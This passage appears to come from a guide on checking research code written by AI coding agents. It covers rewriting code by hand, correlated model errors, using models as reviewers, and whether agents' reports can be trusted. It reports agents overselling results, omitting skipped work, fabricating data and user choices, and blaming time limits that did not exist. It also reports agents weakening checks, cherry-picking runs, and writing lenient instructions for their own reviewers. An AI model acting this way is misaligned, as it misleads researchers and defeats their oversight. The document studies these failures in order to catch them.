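The web browser project Ladybird set a stricter standard. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust. Kling directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts and required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port took about two weeks, produced about 25,000 lines, and caused no new failures in more than 65,000 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions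 running side by side to confirm that they handled every piece of JavaScript identically. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about coding agents, thinks that a trusted version to compare with makes this kind of work much less risky.

Identical output shows that the translation is faithful, but any bug in the C++ version that affects the output will be in the Rust version too. The comparison also works only while both versions exist. Ladybird (2026) reports that the project deleted the old version, about 20,000 lines of code, in March.

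A safety team can use the same approach when it moves an established benchmark to new software. For a new measure of deception, there is no existing reference implementation like CLASS to compare with, so somebody has to write one.

### The deception rates, written twice

As with a single-file reproduction, the researcher should start from the judge's saved comments, not from the saved grades. A single line seems to be enough:

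```python
rate = sum("VERDICT: deceptive" in c for c in comments) / len(comments)
```

The researcher's version counts the comments with a verdict of "deceptive" and divides by the number of comments. For the baseline, it gives 60/500, or 12%, the same as the agent's pipeline. The researcher hasn't seen the agent's code and hasn't written a default for missing verdicts. But a comment without a verdict still counts as honest, because it adds to the denominator and not to the numerator. The two versions also agree on 20% for the fine-tuned model, so the team becomes more confident in an effect that isn't there.

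Matsen's other advice would have prevented this. Coding agents tend to write code that fills gaps with defaults and carries on, which suits a web server but not an analysis. Matsen therefore instructs the agent to make the code stop with a clear error whenever something unexpected happens. A researcher can follow the same rule by hand:

```python
deceptive = honest = 0
for c in comments:
    if c.strip().endswith("VERDICT: deceptive"):
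        deceptive += 1
    elif c.strip().endswith("VERDICT: not deceptive"):
        honest += 1
    else:
        raise ValueError(f"No verdict. Comment ends: {c[-80:]}")
```

Because 40% of the baseline's verdicts are missing, this version will almost certainly stop within the first ten comments and print a comment that breaks off mid-sentence. If the researcher then changes the last branch to count missing verdicts separately, the baseline's rate becomes 60/300, or 20%, and a case-by-case comparison lists 200 answers that only the agent's code graded.

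Rewriting therefore finds the bug only if the author treats an unreadable grade as missing. It can't detect a judge that is too lenient towards long answers, because both versions start from the judge's comments.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the first grader misread wordy models when extracting a letter from each answer. Chen wrote a better grader and applied it to the saved answers, without calling the tested models again. One model's measured accuracy changed by 26 percentage points, and the average change across models was 5 points.

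### When both versions are wrong

A second version is most useful if it is right when the first is wrong. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. If the errors are independent, both versions are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In general, if each is wrong with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

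If the agent's version and the researcher's version are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. When the agent's version is wrong, the researcher's version is therefore wrong 37% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if the errors were independent. Comparing the two may still catch some of these cases, because two faulty programs can give different wrong results.

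In the classic test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would be expected to produce 127 such inputs.

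About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others remembered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

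Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. According to Shape of Code, later experiments also found shared faults, in varying proportions. It is less clear how far shared instructions caused these faults. Knight and Leveson thought their specification was sound, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

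### A second agent instead of a person

Agents can produce extra versions so easily that a team might have a second agent write the reference implementation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. One very faulty program accounts for most of the 115, and without it the expected number would be only about 30.

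Using a different agent often did not change which inputs a faulty program failed on. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie nearly in a line.

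Extra versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The one very faulty program accounts for more than half of the 387. A vote removes an error that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

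Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification, but agents also fail on the same tests when the task is clear. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 mostly older or smaller models on 224 programming-contest problems with precise instructions. About 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and the share rose to 72% on unusual inputs. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

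Studies of question answering and grading also find that models' errors are correlated. The table applies the formula above to several measured correlations, assuming that each version is wrong 10% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models made the same mistakes when judging which of two answers was better.

| Pair | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
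|---|---|---|
| Independent versions | 0 | 1.0% |
| A frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Models from different families, hard questions (Chen) | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| Models from the same family, hard questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

These correlations don't come from research code, so they give only a rough idea of the risk. But they suggest that switching to another company's model may not help much if both models are strong. Pairing a strong model with a weak one makes their errors more independent, but the weak judges Hossain and colleagues used were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many disagreements would be false alarms.

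Comparing two versions of the code misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer, and models' wrong answers match more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

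Adding more models doesn't remove the hardest shared mistakes. In Chen's study, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

People may make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from other research, so the comparison is loose. None of these studies measured how often a researcher and a coding agent make the same mistake in the same piece of research code.

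The better argument for having the researcher rewrite the code is that the researcher knows what the experiment is for, while a second agent has to guess at whatever the instructions leave out. But the one-line calculation above shows that a person can also mishandle missing verdicts without noticing. Writing a branch for each permitted verdict, and raising an error for anything else, makes missing verdicts visible.

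A researcher can also put that rule into new instructions and have another agent, preferably one running a different company's model, write the code without seeing the first version. This seems a reasonable substitute for rewriting by hand when the researcher can state the code's rules completely, but it is weaker when the researcher would discover them only by writing the code.

### What rewriting costs

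Knight and Leveson's students spent an average of about 48 hours on programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, more than half of it debugging and testing. At ten lines an hour, a researcher could write a 30-line grader in an afternoon, but a 3,000-line pipeline would take 300 hours. Knight and Leveson likewise expected that most projects would be able to duplicate only their most critical functions.

The handwritten version will have bugs too. If each version is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong 18% of the time, and in half of those cases it is the handwritten one. When the results differ, somebody has to find out which version is right. A researcher may instead be tempted to adjust the handwritten version until the two match. In the deception experiment, a researcher who gets 60/300 might assume that they lost 200 answers, change the denominator to 500,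 and be relieved that the result, 12%, now matches the agent's.

The researcher also has to update the second version whenever the team changes its definition of deception or the wording of the verdicts. In return, the researcher can rerun the same 30 lines every time the agent rewrites the rest of the pipeline.

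## Using another model as reviewer

A reviewer model is an AI model that looks for faults in work by another model or by another copy of itself. It can read a 3,000-line pipeline in minutes and reread it after every change, whereas a researcher who checks the pipeline by rewriting 30 lines leaves the other 2,970 unchecked. Agents already write code faster than people can read it, so supporters of model review think models will have to do most of the reading.

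Reviewer models have also improved quickly. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors (its recall), and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched one of them (its precision).

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tracks how AI reviewers have improved at finding errors in research papers. The two economists had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, and checking them all by hand would have cost too much. For their benchmark, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), they listed types of error, inserted errors into policy papers, and counted how many each reviewer found. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models found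 five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single inserted error. Recall fell when a paper contained two, in tests that don't yet include all the newest models. This matters for research code because a project with one mistake often has several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on a different model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. Without one, the 99% is hard to interpret, because a reviewer can reach high recall just by reporting many problems. The reviewers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding when a person could skip the check.

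### Ways to set up a review

The interpretability company Goodfire describes three ways to use a model as a reviewer in *You and Your Research Agent*. In the simplest, a critic reads a finished experiment and lists errors and weaknesses in the method. In another, a critic watches the session and steps in when the working agent takes a shortcut, such as making up data because it can't download the real dataset. This can stop a bad run before it wastes days of computing, but the critic has to judge incomplete work. In the third, researchers discuss an ongoing session with a model from another company. In Goodfire's example, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the session transcripts.

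In *Using AI to write better code more slowly*, the software developer Nolan Lawson describes using tools from three companies to look for bugs in the same change and rank them by severity. The main agent waits for all three reports, because it tends to follow the first one it sees, and then investigates each bug to rule out false alarms. Lawson estimates that almost none of the remaining reports are false, but this is an impression from software work, not a measurement.

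Singh and colleagues built their World Bank tool around a fixed checklist because just asking an agent to "review my code" can produce a different kind of review each time. The agent loads saved instructions with more than 60 checks, which the team took from its own peer-review checklists. At first it only reads the code and documentation, without running scripts, opening data or changing files. It rates each finding by how much it could affect the research, and marks whether an agent could fix it, would need more information first, or should leave the decision to the researcher. It then makes only the changes the researcher approves.

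The published test used one small synthetic package with three planted errors: a faulty merge, a forced removal of duplicates, and the wrong kind of standard error. The tool flagged all three, along with a hard-coded file path. A tool that finds half of such errors would catch all three about one time in eight (0.5³), so the test doesn't establish a detection rate. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise on a large, mostly correct project, because the package was made to contain errors.

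### How much reviewers find

The share of errors a reviewer finds depends heavily on the model and its instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected the mathematics, the numbers, the citations or the general consistency of the text. Some reviewers received a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others received 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. The table gives the share of errors the reviewers found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

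| Reviewer | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% / 64% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% / 44% | 53% / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% / 11% | 37% / 51% |
| Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 | 29% / 34% | 61% / 73% |

With the short request, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points. Detailed instructions helped the weaker reviewers most. The length itself may not matter much, because GPT-5.5 found 69% and 76% with a concise version of the instructions.

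Claude Code could run programs and download papers, but with the short request it only read each astrophysics paper and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations. It never downloaded a cited paper in either case. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, always retrieves the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code with the detailed instructions. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, possibly because the models had already been trained on that literature. It is safer for a research team to make an important check compulsory and confirm in the log that it ran.

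Different reviewers find partly different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. AI reviewers might therefore also miss the omission in the deception experiment's paper, which wouldn't mention that 200 answers had no verdict.

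It is less clear whether the second reviewer needs to come from another company. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude. Claude also scored only slightly better when it reviewed its work in a fresh session rather than the original one, and chance could explain the difference.

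These studies mostly used papers and other documents, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested reviewers on general-purpose Python functions, some with bugs that the visible tests had missed. One reading by a model from another company flagged 10.7% of the buggy functions, and eight readings together flagged 30%, along with 16% of the correct ones. The first three groups of reviewers never flagged 57 of the buggy functions, and in 44 of those the bug depended on behaviour that the written instructions didn't settle. Two models classified the bugs after the fact, so this result is only suggestive. The team's instructions likewise didn't settle what to do about the missing verdicts, so a reviewer that compares the code with those instructions finds no contradiction.

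### Comparing a paper with its code

A reviewer that sees only the paper is unlikely to find a fault in the code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of automated research systems. Reviewers were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, hardly better than a coin toss on a balanced set of cases, and 81.5% of the time with the files from the research process.

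Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built ReAgent, an audit tool that checks a paper against its code in two stages. It first lists the paper's claims about methods, datasets, settings and results, finds the code for each one, and looks for mismatches without running anything. It then reruns the experiments and compares the results with the paper. It may repair a file path or a software environment, but it may not change the method.

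They tried it on 96 projects by an automated research system, leaving out 92 others that lacked the files needed for an audit. Three of the researchers had verified mismatches between paper and code in 28 of the 96. The most common were methods that differed substantially from their description (10 cases) and test data or labels that leaked into training or tuning (7). ReAgent judged 78% of the projects correctly at this stage, with 82% recall. From these rates it is possible to work out how many projects each tool flagged:

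| Tool | Flagged, of 28 with a mismatch | Flagged, of 68 without | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| An adapted older audit tool | 28 | 66 | 30% |

All three used GPT-5.4. The older tool has perfect recall because it flagged 94 of the 96 projects, which would leave a researcher with almost as much to check as before. Shen and colleagues had to adapt it to this task, so the comparison isn't quite fair to it.

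Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of those the code didn't do what the paper described. Rerunning alone would have missed these eight mismatches, and ReAgent's first stage caught seven of them. Across both stages, ReAgent judged 71% of projects correctly. The deception experiment would pass the second stage because its numbers are reproducible. It could fail the first if the paper says that a judge graded 500 answers in each arm, because the code fills in 200 of the baseline's grades itself.

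A simple program can do part of this audit. Dong used one to check that every number in a report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log. It flagged none of the 25 reports in which the same wrong number appeared in the report, the results file and the run log, whereas the reviewer model flagged 23 of those. The wrong 12% in the deception experiment would also appear in all three places, so the program would miss it.

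Some benchmarks now apply such checks to every submission. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes one in which agents wrote 135 follow-up papers and a GPT-6-Astra judge answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each paper four times. The first group of questions covers research integrity, such as whether the reported values trace back to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. Only 21 papers passed every question in this group, but many of the other 114 may still have had correct main results, since a paper could fail the group on a single question.

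### False alarms and the time they take

In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. In *In defense of astrophysics*, the computer scientist Greg Durrett (2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own errors. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey had looked at a few that concerned papers he knew. In the first item on the list, the AI faulted a paper for stating that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He found that the AI's proposed correction overemphasised one calibration, of a kind the field generally avoids relying on. Durrett concluded that people had spent their time on the AI's mistakes.

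Torrey checked too few cases to estimate how many of the 872 are wrong, and other experts have had better results with AI checkers. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes were real in all five. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of 316 errors (83.2%) that a GPT-5 checker had flagged in published AI papers. That checker looked only for objective mistakes, not matters of judgement such as whether a simulation agrees well enough with observations.

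But model reviewers raise false alarms on objective subjects too. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on papers without inserted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Among flags about mathematics, though, 30% were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

Dong found that the false-alarm rate for scientific code depended on the wording of the task. Each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the reviewer flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs over eight readings, but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because they didn't solve all of it. When the instructions named the step instead, the reviewer flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Some programs may be mislabeled as correct or faulty, because the benchmark's tests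 contain mistakes.

When most of the code is correct, even a moderate false-alarm rate can make most flags false. With the better instructions, the reviewer flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones in a single reading. In a project with 100 such programs, ten of them faulty, it would flag about 6 faulty programs and 18 correct ones, so only about one flag in four would be right.

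Suppose a project has ten real errors and the reviewer has 90% recall and 50% precision. It finds nine of the errors and raises 18 flags. If each flag takes half an hour to check, the researcher spends nine hours, half of them on false alarms, and one error remains undetected. In general, with *N* real errors, recall *r*, precision *q* and *t* hours per flag, checking takes *Nrt*/*q* hours.

| Precision, at 90% recall | Flags | False alarms | Hours of checking |
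|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 90 | 81 | 45 |

Nine hours is close to the ten it would take to read all 3,000 lines of the pipeline at 300 lines an hour. The review may still be the better use of the time, because someone reading at that speed could easily miss more than one error in ten. If each flag comes with evidence and so takes only ten minutes to check, the 18 flags take three hours.

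Precision also falls as the code improves. After the researcher fixes the nine errors, a second review may raise the same nine false alarms, plus at most one real error. Precision is then 10% or less, even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Keeping a list of rejected flags, with reasons, saves the researcher from investigating them twice.

To reduce false alarms, researchers can tell the reviewer what each piece of code should do, as Dong's second set of instructions did, and require it to support each flag with a specific line and an input that produces the wrong output. A second model can then try to reproduce the fault. This check is better than keeping only the flags that two reviewers raise separately. If both reviewers have 90% recall and their misses are independent, both will flag only about eight of the ten errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 10).

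### Write-ups that mislead reviewers

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, often has AI models review the work of other models on long, difficult tasks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Greenblatt finds these reviews useful, especially in straightforward cases, but describes several recurring problems.

One problem is that the working agent's write-up can convince the reviewer that the agent achieved something it didn't. This sometimes happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated and overstated their results could also look better to the reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more. Even one sentence can influence a reviewer. Le Guellec and Kim asked four models to judge 200 published papers, and adding a sentence saying that the authors had already revised the manuscript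 once raised the acceptance rate from 4% to 18% (summarised in Torres, 2026, *No. 034*).

The obvious remedy is to withhold the agent's write-up until the reviewer has recorded its own findings from the researcher's original instructions, the code and the raw outputs. The agent can still influence the review, because comments and file names in the code also contain its description of the work. A team choosing between several runs should therefore compare them on a number it has measured itself, not on the reviewer's assessment.

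Reviewers also tend to miss cheating unless their instructions mention it and name the type. Greenblatt saw something similar in ordinary work. Agents built a dataset of multi-step questions, but each one contained the answer to one of its steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent presented a neat sample without mentioning the problem, but it immediately pointed out the flaw when asked whether there were any issues.

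A fixed checklist gives the reviewer model specific faults to look for. In one of Dong's experiments, adding an instruction to find what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of faulty programs flagged in one reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. It may also have produced more false alarms. A checklist only covers faults someone has thought of, so it helps to end with an open question, such as what else could have produced this result. Open questions also have a drawback, since Greenblatt notes that models sometimes treat a request to look for issues as a hint that there must be one.

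Working agents that started their own reviews also sometimes gave the reviewer instructions that made the review much less critical. Researchers can avoid this by writing the instructions themselves, storing them where the agent can't edit them, and starting the reviewer from outside the agent's session. The findings should go to the researcher as well as the agent. When a reviewer told one of Greenblatt's agents that part of a task was unfinished, the agent sometimes blamed time constraints that didn't exist.

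These observations come from one person's work, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks near the limit of what those models could do. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. The precautions are easy enough to keep in the meantime, since most only change which files the reviewer receives and who writes its instructions.

None of these precautions addresses the mistakes that strong models share, although adding a model from another company may help, as it did in Song's experiment.

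### Reviewing the deception experiment

Whether a reviewer could find the bug in the deception experiment depends on which files it receives and whether it can run code.

| What the reviewer receives | What it can find |
|---|---|
| The paper | Nothing wrong: the rates, the plot and the standard error all agree |
| The diff, with the description "Fix crash on missing verdict" | The default grade, but not how often the code uses it |
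| The paper and the full code | A mismatch, if the paper states that the judge graded every answer |
| The code and the judge's comments, with permission to run scripts | 200 missing verdicts in one arm and none in the other |

The World Bank tool doesn't open data, so it would at best be in the third reviewer's position, though it might flag the default grade as a risk.

Even the last reviewer would have to count the verdicts unprompted to find the bug. A researcher who doesn't know about the bug can make this more likely by adding a general instruction to the checklist: find every place where the code supplies a value that the model or the judge didn't, and count how often it does so in each arm. For this pipeline, the counts should be 200 and 0, and the researcher can confirm this by opening a few of the 200 comments.

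## Whether the agent's own reports can be relied on

When a coding agent finishes an experiment, it writes a summary of what it did and leaves a log of the commands and tests it ran. Reading the summary takes two minutes and reading the pipeline might take a day, so a busy researcher will be tempted to start with the summary, and sometimes to read nothing else. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from it. If an agent's errors are ordinary slips, it will usually mention the problems it ran into, and a checker can use the summary and test log to decide where to look. But the checker will learn little from them if the agent's errors tend to make its results look better than they are, because such an agent will also tend to leave out whatever makes its work look bad.

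Suppose one pipeline in ten has a serious fault, and the agent notices 70% of these faults while it works. If it reports every fault it notices, a summary that mentions no problems lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 3%. If it reports only two in seven of the faults it notices, the chance falls to about 8%.

In the deception experiment, the agent might report that it fixed a crash on missing verdicts, graded all 1,000 answers and found that fine-tuning raised deception by eight points. It did fix the crash, but only 800 answers have a verdict, so the claim that it graded all 1,000 is false. The agent had reason to doubt that claim, since a missing verdict had just crashed its script. A careless person could have written the same summary, so a single case like this can't show in which direction agents' reports tend to be wrong.

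### What users of research agents have seen

Goodfire found its research agents "biased toward optimism". One agent that couldn't download a dataset proposed to plot the trend it expected to see. Some described weak results favourably, such as calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision and recall, and coin flips would score about 0.5 if half the cases were positive. Others built a write-up around the one input in 100 that gave a positive result, or accepted 100% accuracy without question when a bug had caused it.

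People also often mistake bugs for breakthroughs, but it's hard to see made-up data as an accident. Goodfire doesn't say how often these problems occur, and its examples involve models from 2025. It expects many of them to disappear as models improve.

Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one small project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse (models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A) and to try some further experiments. The agent often skipped substantial parts or did less than Greenblatt had asked, without mentioning this in its report. The skipped parts were typically harder or difficult to check with a program, which suggests that forgetfulness alone doesn't explain the omissions.

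A test log can mislead in the same way. Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they were still running the old code. Another agent ran a setup script on some new machines, saw error messages, but still reported that the job was done.

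Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously deliberate lie. When asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. Greenblatt suspects these problems arise because training rewarded work that looked finished on tasks that are hard to grade. Greenblatt also often leaves agents to work alone, which probably makes the problems more common.

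In April 2026, Greenblatt forecast about a 70% chance that these problems would greatly diminish within a year and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Both estimates are for tasks as demanding for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling, and thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge, which includes some safety research.

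### Overselling in ordinary coding sessions

Overselling means reporting work as more complete, correct or verified than the record supports. To measure how often it happens, the research lab Transluce had a judge model read about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from the lab's own work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports these rates:

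| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a written rubric. It first collected the agent's claims about what it had done or verified, then looked for evidence on each one in the session record. A claim counted as overselling if the record contradicted it, or if the agent said it had checked something it never checked. The judge then excluded cases where an accurate report would not have been easy, the agent had named the specific gap, or a reasonable user would not have been misled.

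Claude Fable drafted the rubric from a rough description of the behaviour and some annotated examples, and Transluce edited the draft by hand. The team tried the rubric on 100 random sessions and compared its verdicts with a small set of hand labels. For every case that the judge marked severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could that no overselling had occurred, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. Most of this effort went into avoiding false alarms among the severe cases, so the 1.8% figure is better supported than the 34.7% figure.

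The larger figure also includes some minor cases. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. A session is counted if it contains a single claim of this kind, even if the agent corrects it later. In a severe case, a planning tool was supposed to interview the user but returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them as settled decisions and presented a summary.

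Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A wrong plot in a research paper might meet neither condition. The claim that all 1,000 answers in the deception experiment had been graded would probably count as ordinary overselling, because the agent had some basis for it and nothing went live. The 1.8% is therefore too narrow a measure of the reports that could mislead a research team.

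Transluce's staff and the people in the public dataset had different tasks and instructions, and may have used different models, so the sixfold difference between the two groups doesn't show that the staff supervise agents better. Transluce doesn't explain the gap. It also warns against comparing models, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. The judge had access only to the session, not the full codebase, and had trouble detecting lies by omission, so it may have missed some cases.

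Transluce also measured how often agents weakened a check on their own work without permission, which affects how far a researcher can trust a test log. It found this in 14.7% of the public sessions, and severe cases in 1.9%. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set unusually detailed review rules that agents could break.

### Papers compared with the files behind them

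Software sessions are only a rough guide to research, where success is harder to define. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents choose, run and write up their own computer-science experiments. Each agent wrote 39 papers, and two of the researchers compared every paper with its code and outputs.

| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
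|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 20.5% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Too little evidence for the topic | 41.0% | 25.6% | 82.1% |

Zhang and colleagues group the first two rows under "fabricated results", which covers a wide range of problems. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run, but a paper also counted if a setting in its text differed from the one in the code, which could be a typing error. Departures from the plan included comparisons that the agent planned but never coded.

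Codex's reports were by far the most accurate, partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often described its work as a pilot study. A researcher could rely on most of what Codex's papers reported about their experiments, even when these were too small to establish much.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups and set the conditions a good one had to meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity question. Ninety didn't match their code, 85 included numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

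Lee and colleagues also read the full working records behind 64 of the papers. In 58, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to check that all its planned runs had finished. The program took its list of runs from the script that launched them, and that script had left out four. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent trusted this figure in later reviews. Nothing in the example suggests an attempt to mislead, but a researcher reading "41/41" would have wrongly believed that every planned run had finished.

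For *Beyond fabrication*, people traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers to the files behind them. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files, but the paper misdescribed them. A paper might give a standard deviation as a mean, one run's result as the average of several, or the baseline's score as the new method's. The other six had no source in the files, although an agent could have calculated some of them without saving the result. The 114 failures therefore don't mean that agents invented most of their results.

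This looks more like bad record-keeping than invention, and people do it too. *Beyond fabrication* cites an automated check of about 250,000 published psychology statistics, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But misplaced numbers can still make results look better overall if agents are quicker to notice and correct the ones that make them look worse. *Beyond fabrication* did not record whether each wrong number was better or worse than the right one. Two of its examples of failed integrity questions overstate the work. One paper claims 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another claims ten repeat runs where there were nine.

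Selective reporting is clearer evidence of bias, because reporting only the best run always makes an agent's results look better. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their working records show they knew they were doing it. If ten runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will on average be about 1.5 points above their mean.

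### Weaker work on safety research

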